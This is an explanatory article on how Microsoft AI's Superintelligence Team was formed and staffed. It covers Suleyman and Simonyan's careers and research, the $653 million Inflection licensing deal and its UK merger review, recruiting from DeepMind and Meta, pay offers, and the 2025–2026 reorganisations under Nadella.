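# Leadership and staffing of Microsoft's MAI Superintelligence Team

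## Suleyman, Simonyan and the creation of Microsoft AI in March 2024

Microsoft created Microsoft AI (MAI) in March 2024 as a division for consumer AI products and research. The division now includes the MAI Superintelligence Team, which develops Microsoft's own frontier models, meaning AI models among the most capable of their time. Mustafa Suleyman, already the division's chief executive, announced the team on 6 November 2025 in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) and named himself its leader. The same day, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that Karén Simonyan would be the team's chief scientist. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human performance at most intellectual tasks. Suleyman calls the team's aim "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays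 under human control and serves people.

Suleyman and Simonyan had come to Microsoft about twenty months earlier from Inflection AI, a start-up they had founded together. Both had previously worked at DeepMind.

Suleyman founded DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg in 2010, according to Hassabis's 2019 DeepMind post on Suleyman's departure. Google bought the laboratory in 2014. Suleyman was its head of applied AI, looking for practical uses of the research in fields such as health and energy, and later became Google's vice-president for AI products and AI policy, according to Stanford HAI's profile page *Mustafa Suleyman*. In August 2019 he went on leave from DeepMind after controversy over some of his projects, according to *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (Turner and Bergen, 2019). Google and DeepMind later confirmed that they had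 looked into staff concerns with an outside lawyer, and that Suleyman had taken management training and was not running large teams, in a joint statement to CNBC printed in The Standard's *DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman investigated over management style*. Suleyman apologised through The Wall Street Journal.

Suleyman, Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman then founded Inflection in March 2022, according to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's decision *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Suleyman was chief executive and Simonyan chief scientist. The company's product was Pi, a free chatbot that it released in May 2023 and promoted for emotional intelligence as much as accuracy. Inflection trained Pi's underlying models itself, so its staff knew how to build large language models.

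### Simonyan's research

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* that Simonyan had "led the development of some of the biggest AI breakthroughs", including AlphaZero. The papers' author lists show his role more precisely.

Simonyan's own contribution is clearest in his work at Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, which gave the VGG network its name. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) asked whether image-recognition networks improve as they get deeper. A *convolutional network* slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across a picture, and each layer works on the output of the previous one. Leading competition entries had used filters of 7×7 or 11×11 pixels in their first layer. Simonyan and Zisserman used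 3×3 filters throughout, kept the rest of the design fixed and increased the number of layers with weights from 11 to 19.

Small filters suffice because three stacked 3×3 layers cover the same 7×7 patch of the image as a single 7×7 layer. If each layer has C input and C output channels, the stack needs 3 × 9C² = 27C² weights, while the single layer needs 49C². The stack also applies a non-linear step three times instead of once, which lets it draw finer distinctions.

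Error fell as the networks got deeper and levelled off at 19 layers. As a check, the two researchers replaced each pair of 3×3 layers in one of their networks with a single 5×5 layer, and this shallower version had a 7% higher error. At the 2014 ImageNet Challenge, a leading contest in image recognition, their team came first in locating objects and second in classifying them. They also released their two best models for other researchers to use.

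A larger group developed AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described the DeepMind program, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. Given a board position, its neural network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. A tree search uses both to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. The program plays against itself using this search, and training then adjusts the network so that its estimate moves towards the actual result and its move probabilities towards those from the search. As the network improves, so does the search, which produces better games to learn from.

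Chess programs had until then relied on evaluation rules that human experts refined over decades. AlphaZero overtook one of the best of them, Stockfish, after four hours of training on several thousand of Google's own AI chips, and in a match of 100 games it did not lose one. It examined about 80,000 positions a second; Stockfish examined 70 million. In *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero counts as the first program to show that a game-playing method can be both general and strong. (General in method, that is: DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game.)

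Simonyan is listed twelfth of 13 authors on the AlphaZero paper, where David Silver, Thomas Hubert and Julian Schrittwieser share first place. Senior researchers are often listed late, so the order neither confirms nor refutes Nadella's word "led". The paper on AlphaGo Zero, the Go-only program that AlphaZero generalised, is better evidence. Simonyan was third of its 17 authors and one of seven people who designed and built the learning algorithm. "A principal builder" would be a safer description than "leader".

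The later language-model papers are the most relevant to Simonyan's job at Microsoft, though his contribution to them is the hardest to determine. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) presented Gopher in *Scaling Language Models*. The model has 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. They tested it on 152 tasks, and it beat the best earlier language models on roughly 81% of those that allowed a comparison. Increasing the model's size helped more with reading comprehension and fact-checking, where the gains were large, than with logic and mathematics. Simonyan was one of 80 authors.

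Three months later, some of the same researchers reported that Gopher was too large for its computing budget and had been trained on too little text. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They found that model size and training data should grow together, so that doubling the parameters means also doubling the tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. Gopher was trained on 300 billion tokens, about one per parameter. With the same computing budget, the group trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its data, or about 20 tokens per parameter. A smaller model also takes less computing to run. Simonyan was eighteenth of 22 authors and not among the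 four whom the paper marks as equal main contributors.

Developers no longer treat the ratio of 20 as a target, because it minimises error for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of serving users afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they now deliberately train small models far beyond it for this reason. Anyone in charge of training a frontier model still has to decide how to divide the computing between size and data, and Simonyan had worked alongside Hoffmann and colleagues, who first measured that trade-off properly.

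### The Inflection deal

On 19 March 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and a number of their colleagues. Microsoft did not buy Inflection, and the CMA decision describes the agreements the two companies signed instead.

Inflection and its shareholders first agreed, in return for a payment, to waive any legal claim against Microsoft for recruiting Inflection's staff. Microsoft offered jobs to all of Inflection's employees, on the condition that this waiver was in place. For a second, much larger payment, Microsoft received a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property. Inflection still owned its models and could sell them to others, and the people who had left could keep using what they knew without risking a lawsuit. Microsoft also enlarged an existing line of credit to Inflection and assigned some of its new recruits to help Inflection with engineering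 for a transition period.

Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright made no sense because it already had its own AI assistant, Copilot, and did not want a second chatbot or Pi's users. Inflection continued under a new chief executive, Sean White, and shifted to selling models to businesses.

The Information first reported the price, citing a person involved in the transaction who put it at approximately $650 million. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* broke this down into $620 million for the licence and around $30 million for the waiver. The companies then confirmed to Fast Company that the two payments were $620 million and $33 million, a total of $653 million. The higher figure in the headline of Fast Company's article, *Microsoft’s Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion*, comes from one unnamed source, who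 included the pay of Suleyman and the other recruits. It remains unconfirmed because neither company has disclosed that pay.

Much of the money was meant for Inflection's investors. Inflection expected to spend $380 million buying back shares, according to an internal document obtained by Fast Company. An unnamed source said that first-round investors would get $1.50 for each dollar they had put in and second-round investors $1.10. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the second round alone had raised $1.3 billion, and repaying all of it at the second-round rate would take more than twice the total price of the deal. Part of the explanation may be that the $1.3 billion was a mix of cash and cloud credit, as Hu and Varghese noted for Reuters in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*.

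The number of people who moved is less certain than the amount Microsoft paid. Hu and Varghese, The Information and Bloomberg all wrote that "most" of a staff of 70 moved. The CMA saw the actual figure and concluded that almost all of the team had moved, but it removed the number from the published text. The $653 million comes to about $9.3 million per person if all 70 moved, or $10.9 million if 60 did.

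Microsoft paid the money to Inflection for a licence and a waiver, so that quotient does not measure the recruits' pay. Their salaries and shares were additional, under separate contracts. Only the $33 million for the waiver was a price for the hiring itself, roughly half a million dollars per person. A Microsoft source told Fast Company only that Suleyman would receive a salary, performance bonuses and shares that vest over ten years.

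### When hiring a team counts as a merger

In 2024 the CMA considered whether the deal's structure made it a merger under UK law. A merger requires two "enterprises" to cease to be distinct. An enterprise is the activities, or part of the activities, of a business. A company that only buys equipment or recruits staff on the open market has acquired "bare assets", which the merger rules do not cover.

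Microsoft argued that each employee had resigned and accepted an offer individually, that no offer depended on anyone else's acceptance, and that some people had stayed or gone elsewhere. It also argued that Inflection still owned Pi and its technology and decided what to do with them.

The CMA looked at the substance of the deal rather than its form. Chatbots and their underlying models quickly go out of date without continued development, so the CMA considered the development team the core of such a business. Microsoft had gained a group with shared projects and working habits that could start on Copilot at once, which it could not have done by hiring the same number of people who had never worked together. The CMA held that the team and its know-how would have been enough to make an enterprise even without the licence. Microsoft's point about individual choice fairly describes how each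 person moved, but it is much weaker because the waiver came first and the offers went to the entire staff.

For the CMA to have jurisdiction, the companies also needed a combined UK share of at least 25% in some product, and the deal had to increase that share. The CMA measured share by web visits to chatbots in February 2024. It counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, and reached a combined share of 60–70%, of which Pi accounted for no more than 5 points. The CMA also decided the competition question in Microsoft's favour because Pi was weak. Rivals did not see Inflection as much of a threat and could readily copy its features. The CMA cleared the deal on 4 September 2024, seven weeks after opening its formal inquiry, according to its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024) case page.

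### The reporting lines of March 2024

Nadella set out the new structure in a memo to staff on 19 March 2024. Suleyman became executive vice president and chief executive of Microsoft AI, reported to Nadella and joined the senior leadership team. Simonyan became the division's chief scientist and reported to Suleyman. Suleyman also took charge of Mikhail Parakhin's group, which ran Copilot, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser, and Misha Bilenko's group, which worked on generative AI.

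Suleyman took charge of only part of Microsoft's AI work. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, remained responsible for AI strategy across the company, and Rajesh Jha kept Copilot for Microsoft 365, the version inside the office software. Nadella wrote that Microsoft would continue building products on OpenAI's models, and Goldman and Kahn later reported that the contract with OpenAI barred Microsoft from pursuing human-level general AI of its own. The job Suleyman took in 2024 was therefore largely a product job, very different from the one he has held since Nadella handed Copilot to another executive in March 2026.

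Less than a week after the memo, Parakhin declined to report to Suleyman and moved temporarily under Scott while he looked for another post, according to Thurrott's *Mikhail Parakhin Steps Aside in the Wake of Microsoft AI Reorg*, which treats the new arrangement as a demotion for him. His products and most of his deputies remained. Jordi Ribas (search and maps), Rukmini Iyer (advertising) and Rajesh Sundaram (Edge) all joined Microsoft AI, whose two leaders had both come from outside the company that month.

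## Hiring from Google DeepMind and other rivals, and what was paid, 2024 to 2025

On 7 April 2024, less than three weeks after the Inflection deal, Microsoft (2024) announced a Microsoft AI office in London, DeepMind's home city, led by Jordan Hoffmann. Hoffmann had worked at DeepMind and Inflection, and is the first author of the Chinchilla paper. The office was to improve language models and their infrastructure, and to build tools for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie many products. Microsoft promised job openings within weeks but gave no headcount target.

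Suleyman was now competing for staff with Demis Hassabis, his co-founder at DeepMind and a family friend. The New York Times described the London office that month as the start of their rivalry, according to Semafor's *Microsoft’s growing AI health ambitions* (2024).

Later in 2024 Suleyman reorganized the leadership of his unit, The Information reported. The article is undated but probably from about September, since OpenAI was raising money and Anthropic was trying to double its valuation at the time. The Information took the change as a sign that Microsoft might have reached the limits of distillation, in which Microsoft trains its own model on a large amount of data generated by another model, here OpenAI's. The new model can do nearly as well as the original at certain tasks, and Microsoft can sell it as it likes.

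Distillation alone was a poor way to build a frontier model, however, because a model that learns from another's answers is unlikely to get far ahead of it. Microsoft also needed people who could train a frontier model from scratch. The Information's claim was an inference from a staffing change, but the timing fits Suleyman's account. He told Goldman and Kahn in November 2025 that Microsoft AI had been working towards "self-sufficiency" for about a year. For most of that year, the OpenAI contract still capped the size of the models Microsoft could train, so he was hiring researchers for work they could not yet do at full scale.

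The recruits of December 2024 were health specialists. Dominic King, who had run DeepMind's health unit, became vice president of a new consumer health team in London, according to Neowin's summary of a Financial Times report. Christopher Kelly, a clinical research scientist at DeepMind and a doctor in neonatal intensive care, joined him, as did two other DeepMind alumni whom Neowin did not name. Suleyman had also once led DeepMind's health work. Press accounts treated King as a hire from DeepMind, but a later chart of Suleyman's organisation lists his previous employer as UnitedHealth Group, an American health insurer.

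In February 2025 Suleyman hired three scientists from DeepMind for a new office in Zurich. Dyos (2025) reported in *Microsoft’s AI boss just raided Google* that two of them, Marco Tagliasacchi and Zalán Borsos, had built Audio Overviews, a feature of Google's research tool NotebookLM that turns documents into a podcast. They had also worked on Astra, a DeepMind assistant that answers questions in real time about what it sees and hears. The third, Matthias Minderer, had been a research scientist at Google Brain and then DeepMind. He wrote on LinkedIn that he would work on vision, a model's ability to understand images and video. All three called themselves founding members of the office, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft AI CEO headhunted 3 former colleagues from Google DeepMind*.

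The three were research hires, but an unnamed person close to them told the Financial Times that they were critical to Suleyman's plan to build AI agents into Copilot.

### The DeepMind recruits of mid-2025

Hiring from Google sped up from May 2025. Business Insider's year-end list, *11 executives and researchers who left Google in 2025*, includes six people who went to Microsoft. Four of them were researchers or engineers:

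- Jonas Rothfuss, a research scientist at DeepMind, left in May and became a member of technical staff, a title that AI laboratories give to researchers and engineers alike.
- Adam Sadovsky, a distinguished engineer and senior director with nearly 18 years at Google, became a corporate vice president in June.
- Sonal Gupta, a principal engineer at DeepMind who had earlier worked at Meta, also became a member of technical staff.
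- Amar Subramanya, a vice president of engineering who had spent 16 years at Google and led engineering for its Gemini assistant, became corporate vice president of AI in July.

The other two, Tim Frank and Dave Citron, were product managers. Frank now runs monetization of Microsoft's AI products, and Citron joined as a corporate vice president in August.

Accounts of Subramanya's job differ. When he arrived, Quartz reported that his team worked on Copilot and Bing. In *Meet Amar Subramanya, the 46-year-old Google and Microsoft veteran*, Smith (2025) wrote that Subramanya worked on the foundation models behind products such as Copilot. Both could be true because Microsoft AI built models and products in the same division.

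The Financial Times gives the best figure for the pace of hiring. It reported on 22 July 2025 that Microsoft had hired at least 24 people from DeepMind in six months, or about four a month. The Asia Business Daily's *MS Hires Over 20 from Google DeepMind* attributes the number to someone involved in Microsoft's recruiting. CNBC's source, also unnamed, gave the figure of around two dozen that Quartz reports. In early August The Wall Street Journal published its own count, which later summaries report differently. Oninvest's *Microsoft has begun poaching Google's AI talent, using Meta tactics* gives it as at least 20 Google employees, mostly from DeepMind, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft AI Chief Raids Google’s Talent Pool* gives it as at least two dozen DeepMind "executives". The word "executives" cannot be right, because Rothfuss and Gupta were not executives.

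The counts agree closely, but they may all come from the same few people, and they do not separate researchers from other staff. Verdict, following the Financial Times, placed Frank in the group from DeepMind, although Business Insider describes him as a Google manager responsible for advertisers' products. The 24 departures were also a small share of DeepMind's staff, about 0.4% of roughly 6,000 employees.

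Some of the recruits may have decided to join Microsoft well before they started. DeepMind used strict non-compete clauses and up to a year of paid leave to keep departing staff from joining rivals, according to Windows Central. If those terms applied to the people Microsoft hired, the six-month figure partly reflects recruiting from 2024.

Suleyman phoned candidates himself, people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal. He described Microsoft AI as quick and informal, like a start-up, and DeepMind as slower and more bureaucratic under Google. He also offered them the chance to make Copilot a serious competitor to ChatGPT. Two new employees told the newspaper they had wanted to escape bureaucracy. According to Oninvest, Google said its staff turnover was below the industry average, but according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, it admitted to higher attrition in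 its AI division.

In August 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported a more systematic analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2022–23 DeepMind accounted for 49% of these hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, named Microsoft's superintelligence team among the rivals taking that share. Zeki's figures suggest Microsoft was less important than his remark implies, since they show Mistral and Anthropic as the main beneficiaries in the region. Worldwide, 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Nolan gave no percentage for Microsoft.

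Goldman and Kahn wrote that the Superintelligence Team included several researchers from Google, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, but they did not name them. The names of those from OpenAI and Anthropic remain unknown. Gupta worked at Meta before she joined Google. Mark D'Arcy, the only prominent recruit from Meta whose name is public, works on creative matters rather than research.

### Suleyman's direct reports in October 2025

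In October 2025 Business Insider obtained a chart of Suleyman's organisation, which showed that he had 17 direct reports and that nine of them had started reporting to him within the past year. The names, posts and backgrounds below come from Windows Report's *Mustafa Suleyman Now Works Closely with Top AI Hires*. The last column groups them by kind of work.

| New direct report | Post | Background | Work |
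|---|---|---|---|
| Amar Subramanya | CVP, AI | Google (Gemini) | Engineering |
| Dominic King | VP, Microsoft AI Health | UnitedHealth Group; earlier DeepMind | Health |
| Jacob Andreou | CVP, Copilot Product | Snap and Greylock | Product |
| Mark D'Arcy | CVP, Creative | Meta and Time Warner | Creative |
| Meghan Perez | VP, Edge Web and App Platform | Not given | Product |
| Sean Lyndersay | VP, Edge Product | Not given | Product |
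| Tim Frank | CVP, Monetization Product | Google | Product and advertising |
| Trevor Callaghan | VP, Responsible AI | DeepMind (legal director) | Policy and legal |
| Umesh Shankar | CVP, Data, Privacy and Security | Google Cloud Security | Security |

(CVP stands for corporate vice president and VP for vice president, the rank below.)

Five of the nine had worked at Google or DeepMind, so the press described the chart as evidence of Suleyman's raid on his former employer. Only Subramanya had a background in building large AI models. The others ran products, health, security and similar functions, which fits a division that still owned Copilot, Bing and Edge.

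Simonyan was still chief scientist and still reported to Suleyman. Jordi Ribas, who had been at Microsoft before either of them, also still reported to Suleyman, and the chart listed him under Bing and Copilot. Three earlier direct reports, Ali Akgun, Michael Bhaskar and Rajesh Sundaram, were no longer on the chart. Sundaram, the head of Edge, had started reporting to Suleyman in March 2024. Their absence shows that they no longer reported to Suleyman, but not that they had left Microsoft.

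The chart leaves out most of the researchers, who worked at least one level further down. Sadovsky had arrived in June with the same rank as Subramanya but was not among the nine, so he must have reported to someone else. Rothfuss and Gupta were not among the nine either, so they must also have reported to someone else.

### Subramanya's move to Apple

Subramanya stayed at Microsoft for about five months. On 1 December 2025, less than four weeks after Suleyman announced the Superintelligence Team, Apple (2025) said that Subramanya had joined the company as vice president of AI. He reports to Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, and leads its work on foundation models, machine-learning research, and AI safety and evaluation.

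Apple did not explain why he had moved. Part of the reason may be that Apple put him in charge of both models and research, while Microsoft already had Simonyan as chief scientist. Microsoft lost the only one of its new direct reports with a record in large models just as it began to build a frontier team.

His exit is nevertheless weak evidence of a wider retention problem. Business Insider's list recorded no further move by the other five people who had gone from Google to Microsoft that year. One departure in six is a high rate for a few months, but the group is tiny, and the others had not been at Microsoft long enough for their staying to prove much either.

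### What Microsoft offered

The firmest evidence on pay comes from internal Microsoft documents that Business Insider saw in August 2025. Microsoft had listed Meta's AI employees in a spreadsheet with their names, locations and positions. These employees worked in groups such as Reality Labs, GenAI Infrastructure and Meta AI Research, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Reportedly Trying to Onboard Meta's AI Talent With Multimillion-dollar Offers*. If recruiters marked a candidate as "critical AI talent", the case went to top executives, who had 24 hours to respond with Microsoft's best offer. The documents also included an instruction to match Meta's pay for the most sought-after people.

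CoreAI, a separate Microsoft division under Jay Parikh, a former head of engineering at Meta, took part in the same campaign alongside Suleyman's division, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft is Trying To Poach Meta AI Talent*. The documents therefore show what Microsoft was prepared to offer, but not how much of it went to researchers under Suleyman or how many people accepted.

*Microsoft Targets ‘Critical AI Talent’ from Meta to Dominate Next AI Breakthroughs* (Ticong, 2025) reported internal pay data from the same period, which showed salaries of over $400,000, stock awards of over $1 million and grants on hiring of nearly $2 million across Microsoft as a whole. Even someone who received all three would have had a package of a little over $3 million. Press reports put some of Meta's offers that summer at $250 million or more, so Microsoft would have had to go far outside its usual pay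 scale to match them.

People who had received offers told The Wall Street Journal anonymously that Microsoft's were lower than Meta's but much higher than what DeepMind paid, especially for experienced engineers. TipRanks reported that two people familiar with Microsoft's process had told Business Insider that multimillion-dollar signing bonuses were becoming more common. In 2026, current and former DeepMind employees were still telling Nolan that "cash-heavy offers" from Microsoft and Meta were one reason for the departures. None of these people gave a figure for a particular Microsoft recruit.

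Suleyman discussed pay in an interview for Bloomberg's The Mishal Husain Show, which Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) dates to 11 December 2025. Asked about Meta's $100 million signing bonuses and $250 million packages, he said, "I don't think anyone's matching those things," according to Briefly's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman says he won't match Meta's high-flying pay*. He criticised Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for hiring a lot of individuals instead of creating a team. He said he had hired "incrementally" and chosen people who suited the team's culture.

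His answer seems to conflict with the August instruction to match Meta, but the two are compatible if Microsoft matched Meta's ordinary offers and not the very largest. It also agrees with what recipients of Microsoft's offers had said. His contrast with Zuckerberg is less convincing. Both men approached candidates personally, and Microsoft's spreadsheet was similar to the "literal list" of people he wanted that Zuckerberg reportedly kept (Fortune, 2025).

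*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Ruoming Pang, who had overseen AI models at Apple, received a package from Meta worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years, and that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, at first turned down a Meta package with bonuses worth $1.5 billion. No pay package for anyone on Suleyman's team is public.

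## The team's announcement and its place under Nadella, November 2025 to May 2026

Until late October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI kept Suleyman's researchers from doing the work the Superintelligence Team now does. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) reports that Microsoft had agreed not to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that performs as well as people at most intellectual tasks. Goldman and Kahn reported that the contract also capped the computing Microsoft could use to train a model. Such a cap limits a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Suleyman called it "a big limitation" for a company as large as Microsoft.

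Suleyman had sounded more content in December 2024, when Patel interviewed him for The Verge's podcast Decoder in *Microsoft AI chief Mustafa Suleyman says conversational AI is the next web*. He said he sorted models into "weight classes" by the computing that went into them, and that Microsoft AI competed in the class of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He left the much larger models to OpenAI, and had little choice under the contract. He said only three or four laboratories in the world would be able to afford models that large, and that Microsoft and OpenAI would not duplicate each other's work.

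Under new terms with OpenAI published on 28 October 2025, Microsoft may now pursue AGI alone or with other companies (Microsoft, 2025). A cap on computing power still applies if Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI declares that AGI exists. An independent panel must now verify that declaration. The cap is well above the computing power used to train the leading models of the time, and it does not cover models that Microsoft builds without OpenAI's technology. The terms therefore gave Microsoft one more reason to hire people who could train a model from scratch.

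Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that come after AGI, so Copilot did not have to depend on the new team's first results. Suleyman described the arrangement to Goldman and Kahn as "a best-of-both environment". In a 2026 amendment, Microsoft kept the 2032 date but gave up exclusivity. Competitors can now license the same technology, so Microsoft has more to gain from models that only it has.

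### The announcement of 6 November 2025

Suleyman announced the team nine days after the new terms, with himself as leader and Simonyan as chief scientist. The team could start quickly because Microsoft already employed most of the people it needed. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* reported that Simonyan and other core leaders and researchers at Microsoft AI would shift their focus to the new work. Microsoft did not publish a list of them.

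Suleyman (2025) called the team "small but exceptional" in *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision*, on the team's web page. The page invited applications in five areas: pre-training (a model's first large training run), post-training (the later stage that teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use tools), multimodal models, infrastructure and products. Suleyman told Axios that he was looking for people with "more fundamental research capabilities", which suggests that he thought the existing staff leaned towards applied work. GeekWire noted that Microsoft did not disclose how large it expected the team to become.

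Suleyman would continue to lead all of Microsoft AI, including Copilot, Edge, Bing and Microsoft's advertising business, according to Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*. In the 2024 interview with Patel, he had said that he spent more than half his time on Bing alone. He now also had to build a frontier laboratory, and he told Axios it would be "a good year or two" before the team produced frontier models. He held both roles for a little over four months.

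### The memos of 17 March 2026

Nadella and Suleyman each wrote to staff on 17 March 2026, and Microsoft published both messages as *Announcing Copilot leadership update*. They announced the merger of the consumer and business versions of Copilot, which had belonged to separate parts of the company. Microsoft had at one point offered more than a dozen products under the Copilot name, which confused customers, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Oreskovic (2026) in *Microsoft’s Satya Nadella bet big on OpenAI and Copilot*.

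Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive who had run product and growth at Microsoft AI, took over the Copilot experience for both consumers and businesses. Nadella promoted him from corporate vice president to executive vice president, the same rank as Suleyman, and made him a direct report. Andreou kept a secondary reporting line to Suleyman, who can advise him but is no longer his formal manager. Ryan Roslansky, Perry Clarke and Charles Lamanna would lead the Microsoft 365 apps and the platform beneath Copilot, while Suleyman kept responsibility for the AI models.

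| Executive | Reported to before | Reports to after | Change in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman | Nadella | Nadella | Gives up Copilot, keeps the AI models |
| Karén Simonyan | Suleyman | Suleyman | None announced |
| Jacob Andreou | Suleyman | Nadella, with a dotted line to Suleyman | Adds business Copilot to consumer Copilot |
| Ryan Roslansky, Perry Clarke, Charles Lamanna | Nadella, since earlier in March | Nadella | Lead Microsoft 365 apps and the Copilot platform |

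Only Andreou began reporting to Nadella on 17 March. Suleyman had reported to him since 2024, and Roslansky, Clarke and Lamanna had started to do so earlier in March because Rajesh Jha was retiring, according to GeekWire. SAMexpert, a consultancy, therefore overstates that day's change when it describes the result as five executives reporting to Nadella in place of Jha, who had run the business side alone.

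To keep models and products connected, Nadella and Suleyman set up a Copilot leadership team of five: Andreou, Roslansky, Clarke, Lamanna and Suleyman. Nadella listed AI models as one of the four parts of the Copilot system, alongside the Copilot experience, the platform and the Microsoft 365 apps. The superintelligence team was to supply models for Microsoft's products as much as do research. Nadella wanted its work to produce better test results, lower running costs and models suited to large companies, as well as research breakthroughs. Suleyman promised "world class models" over the next five years, including versions tuned for businesses.

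Suleyman wrote that the change would let him put all his energy into superintelligence, but also that he would stay involved in much of the daily running of Microsoft AI and support Andreou on product strategy. He seems to have given the second commitment less weight, since within weeks he told The Verge that superintelligence was "purely my focus", according to Telecomlive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman on his ‘transfer’*. Neither memo mentioned Bing, Edge or advertising, so the announcement left open who would run them.

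### The end of the senior leadership team

When Suleyman joined Microsoft in 2024, he also joined the senior leadership team (SLT), the top executives around Nadella. He told Patel that the team met for six hours on Fridays and went through one another's businesses in detail. In May 2026, a person who works closely with Nadella said that Microsoft had "quietly retired" the SLT, according to Business Insider's *Microsoft’s AI Reboot Reshapes Satya Nadella’s Leadership Team* (2026). The article relied on unnamed people close to Nadella and on internal documents.

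Smaller groups took its place. Nadella meets at least weekly with four executives to discuss company-wide operations and governance: Brad Smith (president), Amy Hood (finance), Amy Coleman (personnel) and Judson Althoff (commercial business). He also runs a group of about 35 engineering and product leaders, and meets with the people in charge of Microsoft's cloud infrastructure every two weeks. Suleyman is not in the governance group. Business Insider did not say whether he is in the engineering and product group, though it described him as still close to Nadella.

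Business Insider's account of the Copilot group differs from the memos. It named three members who meet Nadella every week, Lamanna, Andreou and Roslansky, and left out Clarke and Suleyman. *The Next Web*'s "Nadella quietly dismantled Microsoft's leadership structure" repeated the three names, but it was summarising Business Insider and does not independently confirm them. Nadella may have shrunk the group after March, or the three may hold a separate meeting while the group of five continues. The difference matters for Suleyman because the group was his formal link to the products that use his models. If he has left it, he depends on the dotted line to Andreou and his own access to Nadella.

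### From 10,000 people to 650

Business Insider also saw an organisational chart on which Suleyman oversaw roughly 650 employees. In December 2024 he had told Patel that there were "about 10,000 or so people in my org". By his description, that organisation worked across Bing, Edge, MSN and Copilot, and included people who ran an advertising platform, managed sales leaders and looked after content, as well as those who trained models and built infrastructure.

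On these figures, Suleyman's organisation shrank by about 93% in 17 months, from 10,000 people to 650. The percentage is approximate, because he gave the 10,000 as a round number in conversation and the 650 came from a leaked chart, but rounding cannot explain so large a drop. Most of it probably reflects products moving to other executives, since Microsoft announced no cut on that scale in its model-building staff and Suleyman was hiring researchers throughout. Microsoft AI's earlier size is also a poor guide to its research strength, because most of the 10,000 must have worked on something other than training models.

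The figure of 650 covers everyone under Suleyman, so it may not match the size of the Superintelligence Team. Business Insider did not break it down, and Microsoft has not confirmed it. Some of the 650 may work in support functions or on projects such as consumer health, which was part of his organisation in October 2025. The figure gives only a rough upper limit on the team's size in May 2026, assuming that nobody from another division was working on the team's models.

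A leaked chart of managers also shows little about who directs the research. In June 2026 Suleyman told Decoder, in *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, that he organises work in squads, small groups from several disciplines that each pursue one mission. Each squad is run by a "directly responsible individual", often a researcher or engineer with no staff. Managers coach people and help with their careers, but need not run the squads those people work in. Squad leaders change every two or three cycles of six to eight weeks, so someone with no direct reports can be in charge of an important part of a model for several months.

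### Whether Suleyman was demoted

Several commentators took the March memos as a setback for Suleyman. Moneywise's *Satya Nadella paid $650M to recruit his AI chief* argued that Nadella was "quietly sidelining" him because too few people used Copilot. About 15 million of the more than 450 million paid business seats for Microsoft 365, or 3.3%, also had a paid Copilot subscription. In a Recon Analytics survey of over 150,000 Americans who pay for AI, Copilot's share fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in January 2026. Only 8% of workers who could choose among Copilot, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini chose Copilot. *Microsoft Overhauls Copilot Leadership to Drive Enterprise Adoption* (Law, 2026) also treated the 3% figure as central to the restructuring.

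These numbers show why Nadella wanted to reorganise Copilot, but much of the case against Suleyman rests on a product he did not run. The 3.3% refers to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version, which Jha had been responsible for since before Suleyman arrived. Suleyman did run the consumer product, and its results were also weak. Moneywise cites an estimate of about 6 million daily users for Copilot in early March 2026, against roughly 9 million for Anthropic's Claude. Yet GeekWire reported that Andreou had been leading the consumer effort under Suleyman, and Nadella promoted him to run all of Copilot, which would be odd if Nadella was punishing failure in the consumer product.

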